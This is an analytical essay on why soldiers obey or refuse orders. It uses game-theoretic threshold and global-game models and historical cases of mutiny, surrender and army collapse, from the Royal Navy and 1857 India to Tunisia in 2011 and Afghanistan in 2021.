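Let p be the soldier's estimate of the chance that the others will obey. Obeying is worth −4(1 − p) to him on average, and refusing is worth −8p, so he obeys if p is above one-third. Everyone therefore obeys if everyone expects obedience and refuses if everyone expects refusal, so either expectation proves correct. Game theorists call each outcome an equilibrium because no soldier could do better by changing only his own choice.

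Conscience has less effect on obedience than one might hope. Suppose shooting civilians takes another 2 points from each soldier, whatever happens to the ruler. He now obeys only if p is above one-half, but universal obedience is still an equilibrium. It stops being one only when the loss from killing reaches 8 points, which makes shooting as bad for him as being executed. Conversely, a soldier with no moral objection will refuse if he thinks most of his comrades object.

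### How uncertainty settles the matter

A model with two equilibria explains how the same army could either fire or refuse, but it can't predict which it will do. In the 1990s, the game theorists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that a little uncertainty can leave only one equilibrium. In their models, called global games, each player gets a slightly different private estimate of the situation. Tyson and Smith, in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, applied the method to a regime with opponents who may rebel and supporters who may desert.

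A simpler version has only soldiers. Suppose the ruler can survive refusals by a share s of the force, but no soldier knows s exactly. A soldier whose estimate of s suggests that the ruler is doomed will refuse whatever he expects his comrades to do. A soldier with a slightly higher estimate realises that many comrades probably have estimates that low and will refuse, so he refuses too. The same reasoning extends to soldiers with higher and higher estimates. It also works downwards from soldiers who are sure the ruler will survive, and the two chains of reasoning meet at a single tipping point.

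With the payoffs in the table, the tipping point is one-third. A soldier on the borderline can't tell whether he is more or less optimistic than his comrades, so every level of refusal, from none to all, seems equally likely to him. The chance that refusals stay below s is therefore s. He is indifferent when this chance equals one-third, so the ruler falls if s is below one-third and survives if it is above. If killing lowers each soldier's payoff by 2 points, the tipping point rises to one-half, and some rulers who would have survived now fall. So in this version private conscience affects the outcome, even when no soldier would act on it alone.

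Tyson and Smith's full model links desertion by a regime's supporters to protest by its opponents. The regime survives if its structural strength plus its supporters' weighted backing exceeds the share of opponents who rebel. Supporters are more inclined to desert when they expect a large rebellion, and opponents are more inclined to rebel when they expect desertions. Extra repression and extra favours for supporters therefore each affect both groups, so one can substitute for the other.

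Public news has a much greater effect than its accuracy warrants. Suppose each soldier's private estimate of s has a typical error of 10 percentage points, and everyone also reads a public report with a typical error of 25 points. If the report estimates s at 50 per cent, the ruler falls only if the true value is below about 15 per cent. If the report estimates s at 20 per cent, the ruler falls whenever the true value is below about 52 per cent. If the true value is 40 per cent, almost no soldiers refuse after the first report, but about 89 per cent refuse after the second.

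But the 30-point difference between the reports changes each soldier's own estimate of s by only about 4 points. The rest of the effect comes from each soldier knowing that the others have read the same report. A mass demonstration, a resignation on television or a regiment that publicly changes sides could work the same way.

Very accurate public news makes prediction impossible again. Malis and Smith (2022) call it a standard result that several equilibria return when public information is precise enough, because people can then coordinate on either action. In this example, that happens when the typical error of the public report is below about 20 points. In general, it happens when α > √(2πβ), where α and β are the precisions of the public and private information. Precision is one divided by the square of the typical error.

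Tyson and Smith found that a ruler could not avoid the problem just by quietly reassuring officers, because well-informed supporters also care how poorly informed opponents will react to the public news. For example, an officer who knows that the treasury is full may still desert because the crowd believes it is empty.

### Tunisia on 14 January 2011

When mass protests reached Tunisia's capital in January 2011, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali had ruled the country since 1987. By the 14th, 125 people had died, and the security forces had shot 96 of them. That evening Ben Ali flew to Saudi Arabia and never returned to power. His fall set off uprisings across the Arab world, in which other armies behaved differently.

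*How Erroneous Beliefs Trigger Authoritarian Collapse* (Wolf 2024) reconstructs the day from 206 court statements, 99 interviews, recorded telephone calls and video footage. Around noon, many of Ben Ali's relatives went to the airport to leave the country. He planned to send his wife and children abroad too, and at the last minute they persuaded him to go with them to the airport. Around 4:30 p.m., Colonel Major Samir Tarhouni, the head of the Antiterrorism Brigade, heard from his wife, who worked at the airport, that the president was about to leave on the presidential plane. Tarhouni concluded that the regime was finished and went to the airport with a few of his men to arrest the president's widely hated in-laws, the Trabelsis.

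According to the president's pilot, news of Tarhouni's conduct led the head of presidential security, Ali Seriati, to urge Ben Ali to fly out with his family. The plane left at 5:47. Ben Ali expected to return promptly, but crowds and news organisations assumed that he had fled for good. Within an hour the prime minister announced on television that he was taking over as interim president. On Wolf's account, mistaken beliefs drove each stage of the collapse, starting with Tarhouni's belief that Ben Ali was escaping.

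The sociologist Jean-Baptiste Gallopin studied the same day and put more weight on the interaction between commanders. *Fear, Violence, and Restraint* (Gallopin 2018), a summary of his doctoral research, traces the mutiny to the moment when reserve forces faced the prospect of killing civilians on a large scale. Officers were uncertain and watched one another, so a mutiny by a handful of them could sway the whole institution. Gallopin holds that expectations drive such cascades, rather than preferences, career interests or institutional rules.

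The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *When Militaries Turn Against Authoritarians* (2025) gives more detail on Gallopin's argument, which drew partly on a leaked 1,200-page judicial investigation. The commander of an elite unit protecting the Interior Ministry, a description that fits Tarhouni, contacted the heads of similar battalions. Some of his messages were cryptic, some emphatic and some misleading. The commanders followed his lead one after another until the president had lost his protection. They wanted to avoid a massacre and a fight between units, and none wanted to end up alone on the losing side.

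Wolf and Gallopin agree that the action of one officer, Tarhouni, had enormous effects, but they disagree about whether others followed him. Wolf says that Tarhouni's move set off no cascade of defections. The defence minister, the army chief and Seriati all tried to stop him. When Tarhouni told the head of another force about the president's escape, that commander did not believe him at first. Other senior officials abandoned Ben Ali only after his plane had left. Wolf and Gallopin may disagree partly because they have different groups in mind. A few elite battalions could have followed Tarhouni while ministers and generals did not.

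The battalions that mutinied belonged to the police and the National Guard, while the army stayed loyal. Many early accounts reversed these roles. *The Army's Decision to Repress*, for example, tries to explain why the army refused to fire on demonstrators in 2011 after helping to repress a revolt in the Gafsa mining region in 2008. Wolf found no primary evidence that the army had sided with the protesters, and soldiers did kill some of them. General Rachid Ammar, the army chief of staff, told a court on 25 January that he had supported Ben Ali throughout. His testimony deserves some weight because such loyalty was embarrassing by then. The army's loyalty may not have extended to fighting the mutineers, though. According to press accounts, Ammar disobeyed an order to put down the mutinous units at the airport.

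The mistake illustrates Granovetter's warning, because observers saw a regime fall amid protests and inferred that the army must have turned against it. Kuran's point about hindsight also applies to Seriati's later testimony that he had persuaded Ben Ali to go into exile days earlier. Wolf doubts this testimony and notes that many former officials claimed some credit for the fall.

Tarhouni moved only when he thought the president was leaving, although the Trabelsis had been at the airport for over four hours and this was public knowledge. He was therefore not simply a soldier with a threshold of zero. His decision looks more like one in a global game, in which a soldier receives private information that the ruler is doomed and acts on it, except that his information was wrong. The news of Ben Ali's departure then became a public signal, which everyone could see and knew others had seen.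 Wolf compares this with the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, when President Erdoğan used a live video call to show the nation that he was still in charge. Ben Ali issued no such denial during the flight, and by the time he landed it was probably too late.

Tunisia gives weaker support to the claim that expectations matter more than grievances. Tarhouni later said he had been dismayed that the security forces were about to shoot unarmed people while the president's family escaped. His expectations may explain the timing, but without the grievance he might have used the same information to secure the airport for Ben Ali. Ben Ali also fell without the cascade becoming general. Most of the armed forces never mutinied, and Wolf thinks Ben Ali might have survived, at least for a while, if he had stayed in the country.

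### Armies are hierarchies, not crowds

Granovetter thought threshold models were most promising where people have little existing structure and few precedents to guide them. Armies have plenty of structure and precedent. Officers make decisions for soldiers, punish those who hesitate and control much of what soldiers know, so a soldier can't simply decide by how many others have refused. A sceptic could reasonably argue that this makes cascades among soldiers rare.

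Hierarchy can make refusals both rarer and larger. Suppose a force has a thousand soldiers in ten battalions of a hundred. Ten soldiers would refuse an order whatever the others did, and everyone else would refuse once at least 10 per cent of the force had. If soldiers decide for themselves, only the first ten refuse, because they are just 1 per cent of the force. Now suppose that ten of the thousand, chosen at random, command the battalions, and that soldiers always follow their commander. About nine times in ten, none of the commanders is one of the ten who would refuse unprompted, so nobody refuses. About one time in ten, at least one commander is, and that commander's whole battalion refuses. Since a battalion is 10 per cent of the force, the other commanders then refuse too, and their soldiers follow them.

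A ruler can reduce the danger by choosing commanders carefully, but this makes misjudging one more damaging. The benefit also depends on soldiers following their officers. If a battalion stays loyal only because its commander is loyal, the ruler could lose all hundred soldiers at once if that commander is arrested, dies or changes his mind. If soldiers have some loyalty of their own, a commander who mutinies may have nobody follow him. Tarhouni took only a few men to the airport.

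Orders can also keep a force united by helping each soldier predict what the others will do. Lupu explains this with an experiment in which Schelling asked students where they would meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place. The most common answer was Grand Central Terminal, because each student expected others to think of it. Schelling called such a choice a focal point. An order from headquarters is an obvious focal point, since each soldier knows that the others have received it and that officers expect them to obey.

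But an order loses this power if soldiers can see others ignoring it. An order also forces soldiers to make a choice they might otherwise have put off. According to Gallopin, Tunisia's forces reached their moment of collective doubt when they faced the prospect of shooting on a large scale. Contradictory orders are worse, because half the force may coordinate on one and half on the other. The safest order for a ruler is probably one that a trusted unit can carry out before the rest of the army has to decide anything.

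Rulers can also try to keep refusals from spreading by separating the units. OpenGlobalRights cites Saddam Hussein's several layers of security forces in Iraq and a housing complex that Bashar al-Assad built for officers outside Damascus. A battalion that never hears about another's refusal can't follow its example. Separate recruitment, pay and command may also leave one force with little sympathy for another's grievances.

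Separating units doesn't protect against a shared cause, however, and it may make them rely more on whatever news gets through. Officers without a reliable line to headquarters can't check a rumour, and a ruler who has cut communications can't easily deny it. Wolf blames Tunisia's errors partly on people having little time or opportunity to check what they heard. Whether a blackout helps a ruler therefore depends on what soldiers would have learned without it and what they will assume when they have no news.

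*On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2026) describes a related danger in a mathematical model of protests. In the model, a government has limited police and can make only one round of arrests, so each protester's risk of punishment falls as the movement grows. If everyone can see how large the movement is, the threat of arrests stops it before it reaches a safe size. If protesters can't see its size, the government may delay acting to avoid revealing it, and the movement may grow past the point where punishment deters anyone. The model does not cover soldiers, who, unlike protesters, have officers beside them. But a ruler who conceals a mutiny by leaving it unpunished would take a similar risk.

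### The same expectations can keep everyone obedient

A cascade needs someone to refuse first, and in the soldiers' game nobody wants to do so if universal obedience seems certain. In the earlier version where each soldier loses 2 points by shooting civilians, each ends up with 0 if all refuse and −2 if all obey. Every soldier would therefore prefer general refusal, but a soldier who expects the others to fire will fire too, because he would lose 8 points by refusing alone. Granovetter describes the same problem among delinquent boys whom the sociologist David Matza interviewed. Most of them did not think it right to break the law or much want to, but none could admit this without losing face.

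Soldiers may misjudge one another even more than those boys did. Kuran's theory suggests that soldiers under a harsh ruler will keep their doubts private, and if they do, each sees only comrades who appear willing to shoot. Such a force could obey orders to kill for years while most of its members hoped that someone else would refuse. Outsiders could not tell its record from that of a force of true believers.

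A ruler can also restore the expectation that troops will obey after it breaks down. The first troops sent against the Tiananmen protests in 1989 shirked and disobeyed. According to the Guggenheim Foundation's account, Deng Xiaoping's second attempt succeeded partly because of a decisive signal that the protesters would lose. Lupu suggests that human rights advocates try to weaken the expectation of obedience by publicising cases in which members of the security forces have disobeyed, so that others who object learn they are not alone. Dragu and Lupu think expectations have the greatest potential to restrain repression in regimes between democracy and full dictatorship. In their model, a ruler who foresees refusal is also less likely to give the order.

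## Do mutiny and surrender spread between units in wartime?

If soldiers decide partly by watching one another, as in threshold models, one regiment's refusal should make others more likely. Wartime mutinies and surrenders do cluster, but a shared cause can also produce clusters, so clustering alone isn't proof of contagion.

Suppose an army has a hundred battalions that never communicate. For a year, each has a 1 per cent chance of mutinying in any month. Then food runs short, and the chance rises to 10 per cent for another year. A historian unaware of the shortage groups the months by how many mutinies occurred in the previous month. Months that followed five or more mutinies average about ten, while months that followed fewer than five average less than two. Mutiny looks highly contagious, although no battalion has influenced any other.

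The economist Charles Manski called a general form of this difficulty the reflection problem in 1993. Someone who didn't know how mirrors work could watch a person and his reflection move together and be unable to tell which one caused the other to move. News makes the problem worse for armies because soldiers may read in the same newspaper that a regiment has mutinied and that the ruler has fled. The first report can spread mutiny by contagion, while the second is a shared cause.

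Researchers can test for contagion by finding a trigger whose timing is unrelated to the soldiers' mood. They can also trace the order in which units fail, since contagion should follow the roads, railways and rumours that connect them.

### Surrender from one battle to the next

Lehmann and Zhukov (2017), in *Until the Bitter End?*, tested whether surrender spreads in wars between states, using data on 597 battles from 1939 to 2011. For each battle, they recorded how many of each army's soldiers surrendered to each opponent, for a total of 1,720 observations. They model surrender as a global game in which each soldier predicts what his comrades will do partly from what other soldiers did in earlier battles.

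To measure what soldiers could have learned, the researchers added up earlier surrenders in the same war and gave older ones less weight:

past surrenders = Σ yₜ / (1 + r)^(τ − t)

Here yₜ measures surrender in a battle that began at time t, τ is when the current battle began, and r controls how quickly old surrenders lose influence. Another version gives more weight to nearby battles. The researchers applied both versions to past surrenders by the same army, and then to past surrenders by other armies facing the same enemy.

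The results show how much surrender rose when past surrenders rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies. The rise is also in standard deviations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Past surrenders | Weighted by time | Weighted by distance |
|---|---|---|
| By the same army | 0.27 (0.21 to 0.32) | 0.23 (0.16 to 0.30) |
| By other armies to the same enemy | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.31) | 0.19 (0.12 to 0.26) |

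These effects are larger than they may sound, because the researchers measured surrender on a logarithmic scale. In a simulation of a typical Soviet summer battle in the Second World War, their model predicted about 69,000 surrenders if no Soviet soldiers had surrendered recently, and about 297,000 if 300,000 had, roughly as many as at Smolensk in 1941. *Until the Bitter End?* (2018), the version published in *International Organization*, likewise concludes that mass surrender is unlikely without a recent precedent.

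One objection is that soldiers surrender because their side is losing, and that past surrenders are only a symptom of this. Lehmann and Zhukov tried to answer it with placebo tests, which replaced past surrenders with other signs of failure, including the number of dead and wounded in earlier battles and the loss-exchange ratio (the enemy's casualties divided by one's own). Neither measure reliably predicted surrender, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a substantial effect.

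An army can also be losing in ways that casualty figures don't capture. In 1941 German armoured forces repeatedly encircled Soviet armies and captured hundreds of thousands of men at a time. German tactics may have caused both the surrenders at Smolensk in the summer and those at Kiev in September, even if nobody at Kiev had heard about Smolensk. The statistical model controls for features of each army and each war that stay constant, such as a regime's ideology, but can't fully account for conditions that change during a war, such as supply, encirclement or exhaustion.

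The time weighting adds to this doubt. The best-fitting values of r were only 0.005 and 0.007, so old and recent battles count about equally in the model. If the researchers counted time in days, a surrender would keep half its weight after about 139 days at the lower rate. A total that fades so slowly is hard to distinguish from a general record of how badly the war is going. The result holds at other values of r, although the time-weighted effect is smaller when recent battles count for much more.

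I would expect contagion to be much stronger within an army than between allied armies, because a soldier learns more about his comrades from a surrender in his own army than from one in an ally's. The estimated effect is larger within an army, as Lehmann and Zhukov predicted, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily. An enemy that is good at encirclement would produce both the effect within an army and the effect between allies without any contagion.

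Their evidence on prisoners fits contagion better. Past surrenders by the same army led to more surrenders later only if the enemy had ratified the Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners of war. Soldiers may not follow others in surrendering if they expect the enemy to kill prisoners. But neither the Soviet Union nor Japan had ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners, so this comparison may depend largely on how soldiers behaved when facing those two armies.

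Surrenders by commanders had a separate influence. When past surrenders by generals in the same army rose by one standard deviation, surrenders by ordinary soldiers rose by 0.13 to 0.25. Generals were also more likely to surrender if other generals had recently done so. Lehmann and Zhukov suggest that when a general surrenders, other generals' threats to punish surrender become less credible.

A general can also surrender on behalf of everyone under his command. When Lieutenant-General Arthur Percival surrendered Singapore in February 1942, about 80,000 troops became prisoners under the same order, whether or not they wanted to fight on. Prisoner counts can make one commander's decision look like tens of thousands of soldiers losing the will to fight.

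Whatever the mix of causes, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that surrenders are independent of one another. Regime type, conscription and national power explained almost none of the difference in surrender between battles, but an army's recent surrender elsewhere helped predict whether it would surrender again.

### What made a single ship mutiny

Contagion can't explain the first mutiny in a wave. *Grievances and the Genesis of Rebellion* (Hechter, Pfaff and Underwood, 2015) examines what made Royal Navy crews rebel between 1740 and 1820. Earlier researchers had looked only at ships that mutinied, so they could not tell which conditions set those ships apart. Hechter and colleagues compared 62 mutinies with 179 controls, each a ship in a particular year, drawn at random from a list of about 4,400 ships.

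The count includes only mutinies in which the crew seized the ship or stopped it from operating. Forty-five of them resembled armed strikes, and in the other seventeen the crew hoped to escape the navy. About two-thirds took place in harbours and anchorages, often close to the authorities the mutineers wanted to negotiate with.

The researchers distinguished structural grievances, such as low pay and flogging, which sailors expected as part of their position, from incidental ones, such as an outbreak of disease, which they did not expect. Crews put up with a great deal of hardship that they considered normal. Forced recruitment, crowding, foreign service and moderate flogging did not clearly raise the odds of mutiny, but very frequent flogging did.

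Sickness was the strongest predictor. On average, mutinous ships had about three times the sickness rate of the controls, and the risk rose sharply once more than a tenth of the crew was ill. Each additional percentage point of the crew on the sick list raised the estimated odds of mutiny by about 23 per cent. A cut in rations multiplied the odds by about seven, and an accident at sea by about five. These figures are imprecise because there were only 62 mutinies, and the confidence interval for rations runs from about two to 28.

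Cruelty and wages lead the researchers' list of the motives that mutineers gave, and sickness has no separate category. A historian who relied on petitions and trials could easily miss its importance. The researchers took sickness figures for mutinous ships from the last crew list before the mutiny, but used a June list for the controls, which could distort the estimate somewhat if sickness varied with the seasons.

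Sailors on the same ship used illegal oaths and letters of protest to make sure they acted together. Oaths or protest letters appear in more than half of the cases. Sailors signed the letters in a circle so that officers could not tell who had signed first. On the Culloden in 1794, the leaders swore in as many men as possible so that few could stay neutral. These methods addressed the problem that nobody wants to be the first to refuse. They also meant that a ship's crew could fail almost as a single unit while a ship on another ocean carried on as usual.

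Close ties did not always encourage mutiny. Hechter and colleagues found that a larger share of Irish sailors, whom the navy often treated badly, raised the risk of mutiny, but much less on ships where more of the crew had served together before. The researchers suggest captains found well-integrated crews easier to govern.

The study shows that conditions on board could cause a mutiny without any example from another ship. It can't show how often mutiny spread between ships, because the researchers left out the fleet mutinies of 1797 at Spithead and the Nore, two anchorages in southern England. They excluded these because the ships had not acted independently, which made sense for a study of how mutinies begin but removed the clearest cases of ships failing together. Even without those cases, the odds of mutiny were about six times as high for ships in a fleet or squadron as for ships sailing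 alone. Hechter and colleagues attribute this to the chance to bargain with senior officers, though contact between crews could have contributed.

### Festivals and the Indian mutinies of 1857

In 1857 regiment after regiment of the British East India Company's Bengal Native Army rose against its officers. The soldiers shared many grievances, including a rumour that new rifle cartridges were greased with cow and pig fat, which would have offended both Hindus and Muslims. Hayagreeva Rao and Sunasir Dutta analysed the mutinies day by day in *Free Spaces as Organizational Weapons of the Weak* (2012).

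Rao and Dutta used religious festivals, at which soldiers could gather in large numbers away from their officers. The religious calendar fixed the dates, so anger in a regiment could not have affected when a festival fell. They found that a regiment was most likely to mutiny during or just after a festival, and that the risk then declined. Festivals had a larger effect near Christian missions, which may have heightened soldiers' fears for their religion.

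This design avoids part of the reflection problem because it separates the opportunity to coordinate from the grievance. It provides strong evidence that soldiers within a regiment needed to find out what their comrades would do, but weaker evidence that one regiment influenced another. Many regiments share the same festival days, so a festival could lead them to mutiny in the same week even if they had no contact.

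Other evidence from 1857 does show direct influence. On 10 May, soldiers at Meerut mutinied and set off for Delhi, about forty miles away. When they arrived the next morning, much of the Indian garrison there joined them. The British at Lahore heard the news by telegraph and within days disarmed several regiments there that had not mutinied. Disarming them makes contagion harder to measure, because nobody can know which of those regiments would have risen.

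### How refusal spread through three armies

The Russian mutinies of 1905 and 1906 followed a lost war with Japan and months of strikes and peasant revolts. On 17 October 1905, by the Russian calendar of the time, Tsar Nicholas II issued a manifesto promising civil liberties and an elected assembly. Bushnell (1985), in *Mutiny amid Repression*, counted at least 211 mutinies between that day and the end of the year, and 202 more in 1906. A third of the infantry regiments stationed in European Russia in late 1905 mutinied.

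Bushnell's half-monthly counts show how quickly the wave rose and fell:

| Period in 1905 | Mutinies | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Late October | 15 | Tsar's manifesto; troops suppress a mutiny at Kronstadt |
| Early November | 44 | Troops suppress mutinies in Tashkent, Sevastopol and Kiev around the middle of the month |
| Late November | 86 | Government decides to end the revolution by force |
| Early December | 50 | Army announces better pay and food; ministers call for no quarter |
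| Late December | 16 | Punitive expeditions in the Baltic provinces |

The variance of these counts is about 850, twenty times their average of about 42. If units had mutinied independently and at a steady rate, the variance would be close to the average. So the mutinies were far from independent, but a shared cause whose strength changed from week to week could produce the same numbers even if mutiny did not spread between units.

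There are signs of both links. The manifesto reached the whole army, and soldiers took it as a sign that the old structure of authority had changed. Bushnell also writes that one mutiny's success encouraged others. He traces mutinies among Siberian cossacks to mutinies by local garrisons and by reservists returning from Manchuria along the railway. Cossacks were mounted troops from communities that owed the tsar military service, and the government relied heavily on them against civilians. One cossack battalion from the Kuban region, which stopped just short of mutiny, threatened to follow the example of the battleship Potemkin, whose crew had mutinied in June.

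The soldiers' stated complaints are an unreliable guide to why they mutinied. Kuban cossacks had to pay for their own horses and equipment, and two units demanded that the government cancel their debts. But the commander of one mutinous regiment thought such demands were a pretext, and that his men mainly wanted to go home because they would not protect landowners while their own farms fell into ruin. A researcher who sorted the mutinies by the soldiers' petitions might therefore see many local disputes where there was one general cause.

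The French mutinies of 1917 had a clearer starting point. In April General Robert Nivelle launched an offensive he had promised would break the German line, and it failed with heavy casualties. Over the next two months, soldiers in many units refused to return to the front or join further attacks. In *Les Mutineries de 1917* (1967), the historian Guy Pedroncini found disturbances in 49 divisions, nine of them very badly affected. The army had a little over a hundred infantry divisions, so nearly half had some trouble, but fewer than a tenth came close to a general breakdown.

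Most of the refusals took place in rest areas behind the line, where men who were about to return to the trenches could meet, drink and exchange news. Some sang revolutionary songs and called for peace, and many complained about leave and food. They seldom attacked their officers, and units already in the trenches generally kept defending their positions. The soldiers objected more to having their lives wasted in attacks than to fighting the Germans.

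The failed offensive was a shared cause, and it probably explains why so many units became unreliable in the same spring. Contact between units helps explain where and when they acted, because soldiers in neighbouring camps could see others refusing. But the rest areas also gave soldiers the time and space to protest, and a regiment ordered back into the line had an immediate reason to do so. We therefore can't tell from the location of the mutinies how much one regiment influenced another.

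The spread of mutiny is easiest to see in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, in February 1917. More than 150,000 soldiers were crowded into barracks in and around the city, many of them recent recruits or men recovering from wounds. On 26 February troops, including a training detachment of the Volynsky Regiment, obeyed orders to fire on demonstrators and killed dozens. The next morning the detachment refused to go out again, and its commander was shot dead.

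The mutineers then went to neighbouring barracks and called on other regiments to join them. About 10,000 soldiers had mutinied by late morning, and more than 60,000 by nightfall. Soldiers across the garrison had held the same grievances for months, and every unit faced the prospect of another order to shoot. These common causes made the soldiers ready to mutiny, but they don't explain why the mutiny spread between barracks within hours. Some soldiers joined out of conviction, while others may have joined because an armed crowd was at the gate and staying loyal had become dangerous.

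Soldiers at the front experienced the revolution mostly as news. Nicholas abdicated on 2 March, after his senior generals advised him to. The Petrograd Soviet, a council of workers' and soldiers' deputies, had just issued its Order No. 1, which told soldiers to elect committees and to obey military orders only if they did not conflict with the Soviet's. The order was addressed to the Petrograd garrison, but it soon became known throughout the army. Soldiers at the front set up committees too, although most stayed in the trenches that spring. The committees spread because soldiers heard the same news and had the same model to copy, so one regiment did not need to persuade another in person.

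### Why some waves stopped

The British government ended the fleet mutiny at Spithead with concessions, granting better pay and pardoning the mutineers, but it ended the one at the Nore by force. There it refused further demands and cut off the ships' supplies. Ships began to leave the mutiny, some under fire from those that remained, and each departure left the rest more exposed. The return to duty spread from ship to ship, as the mutiny had. The authorities hanged more than twenty men in addition to Richard Parker, the mutineers' best-known leader.

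The French army combined concessions with punishment. General Philippe Pétain, who replaced Nivelle in May, stopped large offensives and improved leave, food and rest. Courts martial convicted thousands of soldiers and passed 554 death sentences, according to Pedroncini, but the army carried out fewer than fifty. Pétain changed so much at once that it is hard to say which measure mattered most, but ending the attacks probably did more than the punishments because it removed the order that soldiers were refusing. By autumn the army could again carry out limited offensives.

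Russia in 1905 is a harder case, because neither explanation fits the timing. Troops had suppressed mutinies in several cities by the middle of November, yet mutiny was at its worst in the next two weeks. There was no similar use of force in late November or early December that might have frightened soldiers elsewhere. On 6 December the army announced more meat, a tea and sugar ration, and pay two and a half to three times as high. Bushnell gives these concessions only a marginal role in ending the mutinies, since soldiers who had just won so much by mutiny had good reason to demand more.

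In Bushnell's account, the wave ended because of events outside the army. The government turned to open repression, which provoked armed resistance by workers and put soldiers' lives at risk. The repression also led soldiers to reconsider their belief that the old authority had lost control. Bushnell can seldom say which event changed soldiers' minds in a particular unit. But the explanation fits the speed of the change, because public evidence that the regime meant to survive could alter every soldier's expectations at once.

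Units that had mutinied in November were suppressing the revolution by the middle of December. The government even sent Kronstadt sailors who were under arrest in their barracks on a punitive expedition to what is now Estonia. It promised to remit their punishment if they behaved well, and assigned one officer or petty officer to every four sailors. Their commanders learned that nobody would hold them responsible for shooting innocent people by mistake. A unit's earlier mutiny therefore did not guarantee that it would refuse to kill civilians.

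The regime also survived because it did not need every unit. About 60,000 cossacks were on duty in European Russia in October, and small groups of them could often disperse crowds that infantry would not face. Bushnell thinks the regime might well have collapsed without them. At least 26 cossack units also mutinied by the end of the year. The Ministry of War was so alarmed by the mood in the Don region that it put off calling up seventeen more regiments, and eventually called up only three. The other fourteen had no chance to mutiny in the field, so the count of mutinies understates how far the discontent spread.

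The Russian mutinies of 1917 did not stop in the same way. Nicholas sent troops towards Petrograd, but they turned back without retaking the city, and once he had abdicated, soldiers had no old authority to return to. The Provisional Government wanted to continue the war, while many soldiers looked to the Soviet and their own committees. When the government launched an offensive in June, some units attacked, but others held meetings, refused to advance or would not relieve the men in front of them. In July a German and Austro-Hungarian counter-attack turned the offensive into a rout.

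The government then restored the death penalty at the front, but officers often lacked reliable troops to enforce it. French soldiers had similarly refused to attack only weeks earlier. Pétain could stop the offensives and still command the army, but Russian soldiers could choose between rival authorities and increasingly hoped for immediate peace. After the Bolsheviks took power in October and called for an armistice, soldiers left for home in huge numbers.

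## Why do whole armies sometimes collapse within weeks?

The Russian army took most of 1917 to collapse. Some more recent armies have lost nearly all their units in a few weeks, even though they had more soldiers than their attackers. Such rapid collapses are strong evidence that units don't fail independently but, like the clusters of wartime mutinies, they could result from a shared cause, contagion or both.

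### Afghanistan in 2021

Over two decades the United States spent nearly $90 billion on Afghanistan's army, air force and police. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR), puts the US decision to withdraw first among the immediate causes of their collapse. On 29 February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha, promising to remove all its troops and contractors.

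American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes in 2019, or over 600 a month. After the US agreement with the Taliban, the rate fell below 100 a month. The contractors who kept the Afghan air force flying had left by the end of June 2021. General Sami Sadat, a former corps commander, told SIGAR that 60 per cent of the Black Hawk helicopters were out of service within months. The army badly needed aircraft because the Taliban had cut many of the roads to its bases. Soldiers in isolated posts ran short of food, water and ammunition, and many had gone months without pay.

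These losses affected the whole force, and they came before most of the territory fell. The Long War Journal, an American website that tracks militant groups, counted who controlled Afghanistan's districts:

| 2021 | Taliban | Contested | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | 77 | 194 | 129 |
| Mid-June | 104 | 201 | 94 |
| Mid-July | 216 | 118 | 73 |

Up to mid-June the Taliban gained about 4 per cent of the remaining districts each month. In the following month they gained 38 per cent. The provincial capitals held out longer and then fell faster. Zaranj fell on 6 August, Sheberghan the next day, and Kunduz, Sar-e Pul and Taloqan on 8 August. Herat, Kandahar and Lashkar Gah had fallen by the 13th, and the Taliban entered Kabul on the 15th.

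SIGAR describes a "domino effect" in which attacks and negotiated surrenders brought down one district after another. In May, the Taliban sent village elders to surrounded outposts to tell the soldiers that no reinforcements were coming. In four provinces, 26 outposts and bases surrendered after private talks. The Taliban offered cash and amnesty, and publicised the surrenders. A soldier who saw these reports learned that nobody had rescued the garrisons and that the men who surrendered had lived. In Lehmann and Zhukov's battle data, too, surrender spread mainly where soldiers could expect the enemy to spare prisoners.

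Losing a base also harmed neighbouring bases in ways unrelated to morale. It freed Taliban fighters to attack elsewhere, closed roads, and drew in the commandos and aircraft that every other base relied on. Suppose an army's reserve can relieve four outposts at a time, and a besieged outpost has a 10 per cent chance of falling if relieved and a 60 per cent chance if not. If the enemy besieges four outposts, the army loses 0.4 of an outpost on average. If the enemy besieges sixteen, it loses 7.6. Quadrupling the number of sieges therefore multiplies the average losses by nineteen, even if the fall of one outpost doesn't affect morale at the others.

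The sudden acceleration after mid-June could therefore have come from contagion, an overstretched reserve, or the departure of the mechanics in the same weeks. The number of units that failed doesn't identify the cause either. Six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved by the time President Ashraf Ghani fled on 15 August, but in the shock model a severe enough shared loss can produce that many failures without contagion.

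The seventh corps, the 215th in Helmand, kept fighting for two days after Ghani fled and stopped only when ordered to. This may be partly because Lashkar Gah, Helmand's capital, was one of the few cities that government reinforcements had reached in early August. The commandos, who had the best training and the closest American support, also kept fighting in many places until they were exhausted. The last province to fall was Panjshir, a mountain valley with a long history of resisting the Taliban. But that history was not enough by itself, since much of the north was also known for resisting the Taliban, who still captured seven northern provinces in five days.

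The 215th Corps had already collapsed in 2015, the year the Taliban also captured Kunduz and held it for about two weeks. Those failures didn't bring down the rest of the army. The United States sent special forces and aircraft to recover lost territory, and later returned Marines to Helmand. Afghan soldiers could see other units fail in both 2015 and 2021, but in 2021 they had much more reason to think that nobody would come to help. This suggests that failure spread through the whole army only once it had lost American protection.

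Much of SIGAR's evidence on morale comes from interviews with former Afghan officials and officers, who had an interest in blaming the Americans. The US Defense and State Departments mostly declined to answer SIGAR's questions. The claim that the Doha agreement destroyed the will to fight depends largely on those interviews, though the evidence for the fall in airstrikes and the dates of the surrenders does not.

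### The Afghan army that outlasted its ally

An earlier Afghan army kept fighting for three years after the last Soviet troops supporting it left on 15 February 1989. Many foreign observers had expected President Najibullah's government to fall within months. In March the mujahideen, the rebels fighting the government, attacked the eastern city of Jalalabad with Pakistani help. The garrison held, and by the summer the siege had failed. The soldiers there had a strong reason not to surrender, because some mujahideen had killed soldiers who did.

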